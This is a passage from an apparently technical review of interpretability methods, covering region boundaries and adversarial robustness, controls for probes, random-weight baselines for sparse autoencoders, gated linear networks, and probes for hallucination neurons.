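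The most direct test comes from Croce and colleagues, who moved the boundaries deliberately. They penalised a network during training if an image was too close to either a region boundary or the decision boundary, then compared it with a network that had only the second penalty. For each network, they calculated a proven lower bound on the average change needed to alter a decision, and used an attack to find an upper bound:

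| Data and hidden layers | Both penalties | Decision-boundary penalty only |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1 layer | 0.69–1.69 | 0.35–1.69 |
| MNIST, 10 layers | 0.48–1.48 | 0.20–1.62 |
| Traffic signs, 1 layer | 0.69–0.69 | 0.48–0.63 |
| Traffic signs, 10 layers | 0.64–0.67 | 0.12–0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 1 layer | 0.50–0.85 | 0.31–1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 10 layers | 0.68–1.18 | 0.13–1.15 |

The extra penalty raised the lower bound in all six cases but the upper bound in only three. On traffic signs the ranges do not overlap, so the networks with both penalties were more robust. On the other data sets, the penalty may only have made robustness easier to prove, since verification is easier when few neurons can switch near an image. In one experiment, the full method cut the time to check 1,000 images from nearly 2,000 minutes to between 35 and 79.

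Networks can also resist attacks without becoming easy to verify. Adversarial training, which includes attacked images in the training data, reduced a convolutional MNIST network's error under attack from 74% to 3%, but the verification methods could not certify any of its test images. This suggests that resisting known attacks does not require pushing region boundaries far from the data.

Fahradyan and colleagues propose that region migration is caused by massive activations, a few values in a hidden layer that grow far larger than the rest. A large enough value can push a layer's input away from the boundaries of all the layer's neurons, provided each neuron gives that value enough weight. When the researchers set the four largest activations to zero in a small language model trained on Shakespeare, local complexity rose from 11.7 to 43.1, and the share of predictions that survived an attack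 fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. Zeroing four random activations had little effect.

This is good evidence that massive activations keep boundaries away from the data, but weaker evidence that distant boundaries protect the network. The same intervention cut ordinary accuracy from 63.5% to 26.0%, and a network that badly damaged might be easier to fool for other reasons. Accuracy fell less in a small vision transformer, from 71.9% to 59.4%, but the share of surviving predictions still dropped from 39.8% to 21.9%.

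Region migration is one of the competing explanations of ordinary grokking. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) attributes the delay to a mismatch between the weights that fit the training data and those that fit the validation data. The paper reports a way of dividing the data that reliably prevents the delay without changing the network, the optimiser or the amount of data. This intervention tests the cause more directly than watching two curves change together, but it concerns delayed generalisation, not delayed robustness.

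Humayun and colleagues say they do not know why migration happens so late. Long training changes margins, gradients and weights as well as boundaries, so the late fall in local complexity may be more a sign of robustness than a cause of it. Researchers could test this by training networks of the same design for the same time, matching them on accuracy and d_D, and varying only how close the region boundaries come to the data. If the networks with more distant boundaries still withstood AutoAttack better, density itself would affect robustness.

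## What a readable code does and does not show about meaning

If a classifier can predict from a layer's activation code whether a text is toxic, it is tempting to conclude that the network represents toxicity. That conclusion combines five claims, and each needs its own control:

| Claim | Control | Result that supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The property is decodable from the code | The same probe, trained on arbitrary labels | It does much worse on the arbitrary labels |
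| Training put the property there | The same network with random weights, or random hyperplanes on the layer's own inputs | The trained code does clearly better |
| The bits carry the property, and not only the magnitudes | A probe on the real-valued activations | The bits do nearly as well |
| The network uses the property | Altering the relevant neurons, and random neurons for comparison | The output changes as expected, and more than with random neurons |
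| The result holds when source and style change | Data matched for source and format, or data from a new source | The probe still works |

A control for whether training contributed anything at all needs random weights throughout the network. Applying random hyperplanes to a trained layer's inputs tests only that layer's own boundaries.

### A readable property or a capable probe?

A flexible probe can learn a task by itself, using the network's features only to tell inputs apart. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how often this happens. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model whose vector for each word depends on the sentence around it. The probes predicted each word's part of speech from 45 possible tags.

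For comparison, they gave every distinct word a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo had no reason to represent these tags, so a probe could succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. They call this a control task, and define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task:

| Source of the vectors | Linear probe, real tags | Linear probe, random tags | Probe with a hidden layer, real tags | Probe with a hidden layer, random tags |
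|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 97.1% | 95.5% |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 97.3% | 92.8% |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 97.0% | 88.2% |

The probe with a hidden layer learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so we can learn little about ELMo from its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and hardly affected accuracy on the real tags.

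The untrained network came within a point of ELMo on real tags, but it was also better at random tags. Probes on its vectors therefore seem to rely more on recognising words. Only the part of the network that combines a word with its context was untrained, and the network still received ELMo's trained vectors for individual words.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a representation cannot contain what a random task requires. Its probing method reached 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the paper, although other tests suggested the opposite. The objection also holds for activation codes. If a code identifies each word precisely, even a very simple probe can learn random tags, so low selectivity may reflect the code rather than the probe.

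Control labels are more informative when they preserve a suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognising a state's position. The paper therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position, which preserves that shortcut and removes any other connection between states and labels. All 50 probes did better with real labels than with shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other.

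The same method would suit the toxicity features, which may partly reflect a text's source. Researchers could shuffle the toxicity labels within each source and train a second probe on the shuffled labels. Only the amount by which the original probe outperforms the second would count as evidence about toxicity.

### Features from models that never trained

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied the random-weights control to sparse autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into a long list of features. It compared language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters to versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge which words activated the feature.

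In the larger models, these explanations worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones. However, features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random models stayed tied to one token or a few. A group of codes for many different words with related meanings is therefore better evidence of training than a group for a single word or symbol.

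The choice of random weights also mattered. Heap and colleagues tested random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the models' actual weights from before training. The matched weights gave results closer to those of the trained models, so a comparison that uses only the starting weights could exaggerate what training added.

Heap and colleagues discuss earlier work on chess, which found that trained models gave much more meaningful features than random ones. They suggest that language is different because many concepts correspond to rare words, so text is already sparse in a way that matches its meaning. A useful chess concept, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare. If they are right, controls with random models are especially important for codes from language models.

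In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature turns on when the model's activation vector lies far enough along a fixed random direction. Training can change the threshold and the feature's effect on the autoencoder's output, but not the direction. This is close to applying random hyperplanes to a trained layer. The other versions fix the directions that features write to, or keep those directions near their random starting points.

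These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. When probes could use only a few features, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained autoencoders 0.72. However, the baseline that keeps directions near their starting points lets each one turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. The activations also came from trained language models, so the results cast doubt on the autoencoder's features but not on the idea that the activations contain meaningful information.

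### How much accuracy do trained bits recover?

The strongest evidence that on/off bits matter comes from the experiment in which Lakshminarayanan and Singh kept a trained network's bits and relearned all the weights from a random start. It rests on an exact way of separating the two. A path runs from one input value to the output through one neuron in each layer. For a network without biases, the output is

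f(x) = Σₚ xₚ Aₚ(x) vₚ,

where xₚ is the input value at the start of path p, and vₚ is the product of the weights along it. Aₚ(x) is 1 if every neuron on the path is on and 0 otherwise. The experiment takes A from one network and learns v in another.

The earlier discussion gave the result for one network and one training algorithm. The full set shows much more variation:

| Network and training algorithm | Random bits | Trained bits | Ordinary training | Share of the gap closed |
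|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, SGD | 95.85% | 97.10% | 97.85% | 63% |
| MNIST, fully connected, Adam | 96.02% | 97.82% | 98.14% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, SGD | 58.92% | 63.06% | 67.02% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, Adam | 64.86% | 71.40% | 72.43% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with averaging, SGD | 67.36% | 78.52% | 78.90% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with averaging, Adam | 67.09% | 79.68% | 80.32% | 95% |

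Lakshminarayanan and Singh conclude that the gates store almost all the information a network learns. That fits the networks that average each channel over the whole image after the last convolutional layer, but in one of the networks without this averaging, the trained bits closed only half the gap.

They also took bits from one network at six stages of training. Accuracy rose from 72% with bits taken after ten passes through the data to 79.43% with bits taken after 60 passes. In the networks that Srivastava and colleagues studied, most bits had settled after about three passes. The relatively few bits that change later may therefore matter a great deal.

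The second network's accuracy is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because the second network never receives the first network's magnitudes. Training must have improved the bits, since bits from an untrained network gave lower accuracy in every row. But the second network also receives the image, so its accuracy does not come from the bits alone. Bits from late layers may also nearly determine the first network's answer, in which case the second network mostly has to learn to read that answer from the bits. The result shows that the bits jointly carry class information, but not that any single bit stands for a concept.

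The result also leaves open whether the trained neurons' boundaries matter, since the bits could just roughly record how the trained activations are arranged. To test this, one could apply random hyperplanes to each trained layer's inputs and give the resulting bits to the second network. If accuracy stayed near 80%, the arrangement of the activations would explain it.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh discuss a rival view from Fiat and colleagues, who proposed that ReLU networks work well mainly because training adjusts their weights, not their gates. Fiat and colleagues tested networks with one hidden layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where ordinary ReLU networks did only slightly better than networks with fixed random gates. The MNIST rows above are consistent with this result, since random bits already give about 96% and trained bits beat them by less than 2 points. On CIFAR-10, trained bits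 beat random bits by 4 to 13 points, so learned gates may matter more on harder tasks.

### Networks whose gates never learn

A network can depend completely on its gates even if training never touches them. Veness, Lattimore and colleagues (2019), in *Gated Linear Networks*, built networks in which random hyperplanes set every gate. Each neuron estimates the probability that the input belongs to a class by combining the estimates pᵢ from the previous layer:

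output = σ(Σᵢ wᵢ logit(pᵢ)),

where σ is the sigmoid and logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) is its inverse. The gates select which list of weights w the neuron uses. One hyperplane gives a choice of two lists, and four hyperplanes give a choice of 16.

Suppose a neuron receives estimates of 0.8 and 0.6, whose logits are 1.39 and 0.41. If its gate is on, it uses weights of 1 and 0.5, and its output is σ(1.59), or 0.83. If its gate is off, it uses weights of 0.2 and 0.5, and its output is σ(0.48), or 0.62. During training, the neuron compares its output with the correct answer and adjusts only the set of weights it has just used, leaving the hyperplanes unchanged.

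Veness and colleagues used ten such networks, one for each digit, and reached 98% accuracy on a version of MNIST with straightened digits after a single pass through the training data. *Online Learning with Gated Linear Networks* (2017) had already proved that, under suitable conditions, these networks can learn any bounded measurable function, a very broad class.

For a given set of gates, the sigmoids and logits between layers cancel, and the network reduces to a chain of matrix multiplications. If every input had the same gates, the whole network could do no more than a single neuron. Yet the gates are essentially a random-hyperplane hash, as Veness and colleagues point out, so inputs in similar directions tend to have similar gates and receive similar predictions.

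Random gates can even make a new property readable. In another test, the networks learned a series of tasks, each with MNIST's pixels shuffled differently, and forgot earlier tasks much less than a standard network did. Veness and colleagues explain that images from different tasks have very different gate patterns, so learning one task mostly changes weights that the others do not use. A probe could therefore probably identify the task from the gates alone. The network benefits from these differences in gate patterns, although training did not create them.

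### Hallucination neurons and random neurons

Studies of hallucination, in which a language model states a false answer as fact, provide useful examples of controls. The three studies below use activation values rather than binary codes, so they are only indirect evidence about whether binary codes would work.

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for a small set of neurons that predicts hallucination. They collected 1,000 questions that a model answered correctly in all ten attempts and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For each neuron, they measured the length of the vector it added to its layer's output, relative to the length of the whole output. They then trained a linear probe on these measurements, with a penalty that sets most neurons' weights to zero.

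Across six models, probes on the selected neurons detected hallucinations on general-knowledge questions with 70.1% to 83.6% accuracy, compared with 56.1% to 68.4% for the same number of random neurons. The selected-neuron probes also worked on biomedical questions, although they were trained only on general knowledge. On questions about things that do not exist, five of the six scored between 71.9% and 96.7%. The sixth, for Llama-3.1-8B, scored 43.1%, below the 50.6% for random neurons.

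The selected sets were very small, with only about nine neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. Random neurons do much better in larger sets. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ranked neurons by how differently they behaved before true and false answers, at the last token of the prompt. They then compared several sets of about 4,000 neurons:

| Neurons in the probe | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
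|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The random sets had slightly higher AUROCs than the highest-ranked neurons for every model. One likely reason is that the highest-ranked neurons repeat much of the same information. The ranking is still informative, since the lowest-ranked neurons did little better than chance.

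On the TriviaQA questions, the highest-ranked sets of 4 to 256 neurons beat the average random set for all three models, and the margin was largest for the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, choosing neurons by rank helped Mistral and Llama only in smaller sets and never helped Qwen.

Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Readable but Not Controllable*, found a similar pattern in medical question answering. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.767 to 0.863 on four models, while probes on 500 random neurons from the same layer reached 0.763 to 0.859. Selecting neurons helped mainly when the probes used fewer than about 50.

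A test on randomly chosen neurons in a trained model shows whether a signal is concentrated in a few neurons or spread across many, but not whether training created it. Gao and colleagues applied their probes to the models as they were before instruction tuning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. The probes still worked well above chance, so the signal does not depend on instruction tuning. Testing whether it depends on training at all would require an untrained model, whose weights are random.

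### Does changing the neurons change the behaviour?

Even a property that training created may not affect the network's output. Testing this requires an intervention, but the effect of flipping an on/off bit is hard to interpret because it depends on the size of the neuron's pre-activation. In the three-neuron network described at the start, the input (0.3, 0.4) gives an output of 0.7 with the third neuron off. Forcing that neuron on would add its pre-activation of −0.3 and lower the output to 0.4. For the input (8, 6), forcing the same neuron off would lower the output from 27 to 14.

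Gao and colleagues multiplied the activations of their selected neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading information, abandon correct answers when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests, though in some models compliance fell at intermediate factors.

These results suggest that the neurons influence a general tendency to comply, which differs from the property the probe detected. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that suppressing or amplifying the neurons alone is not enough to control hallucination effectively. In the main text, they compare the selected neurons with random ones when testing detection but not when testing this intervention, so scaling an equal number of other neurons might have had some of the same effect.

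Vankadaru and colleagues included that control. Altering their selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference that was not statistically significant. They also tried steering along the strongest overall pattern in the activations and along the average difference between correct and hallucinated answers. In 16 combinations of model and data set, targeted steering was never significantly better than the controls.

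They conclude that a signal can be easy to read without providing a way to control the model. This conclusion applies only to changes at a single layer, and some of the tests were weak. For one data set, several comparisons included fewer than 50 hallucinated answers.

### Recognising the data set instead of the error

The medical probes may also predict hallucination by recognizing which question set a question came from, because Vankadaru and colleagues pooled four sets on which the models had very different error rates. PMC-LLaMA, for example, hallucinated on 75% of the MedQA exam questions but only 7% of the questions in the artificial part of PubMedQA.

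Suppose a detector uses only the data set a question comes from, and gives every question in that set a score equal to the model's hallucination rate on it. The published counts are enough to work out its AUROC:

| Model | Probe on pooled data | Data set alone | Probe trained and tested on MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.808 | 0.72 | 0.661 |
| Meditron | 0.796 | 0.77 | 0.582 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.767 | 0.76 | 0.586 |
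| Llama-3.1 | 0.863 | 0.67 | 0.785 |

For PMC-LLaMA and Meditron, a classifier that only recognised the data set would do nearly as well as the probe. Some sets have multiple-choice questions and others ask for a yes or no, so almost any few hundred neurons might reveal which set a question came from. This could partly explain why random neurons did so well. It could also explain why steering failed, because pushing activations towards those typical of another data set would not obviously correct an answer.

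Llama-3.1's probe did well within MedQA, and one trained on another set of medical exam questions still had an AUROC of 0.762 on MedQA. PMC-LLaMA's probes had AUROCs of only 0.41 to 0.57 when trained on one data set and tested on another. The evidence that a probe detects hallucination itself is therefore much stronger for Llama-3.1 than for PMC-LLaMA, a difference that is hard to see in the pooled scores.

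Studies also differ in what they reuse when testing on new data. Gao and colleagues applied the same trained probe to new questions, so both the neurons and their weights had to remain useful for the probe to work. Derogar Odolou and colleagues reused only the choice of neurons and trained a new probe on each data set. Randomly chosen neurons also work in that setting, so success there is weaker evidence that the selected neurons have a stable meaning.

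### When preserved geometry is enough

For some uses, it does not matter whether a code reflects learned meaning. A monitor that warns about unfamiliar images needs to separate them from normal ones at an acceptable rate of false alarms. If random hyperplanes do this equally well, a monitor that uses them is just as useful and may be easier to build.

A random layer roughly preserves the order of similarity among its inputs, but that order can itself be a product of training. Two photographs of dogs against different backgrounds may be far apart as pixels but close together in the late layers of a trained classifier, because earlier layers have learned to ignore the backgrounds. A random layer applied to those late-layer outputs would then give the two photographs similar codes because of what the classifier had learned.

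This account fits the earlier nearest-neighbour results on CIFAR-10, where codes did slightly worse than the values they came from. Inheriting class structure from those values does not make the codes less useful for finding similar images, but it undermines attempts to explain the network by naming individual bits, because different sets of random hyperplanes could produce equally useful codes with different bits.
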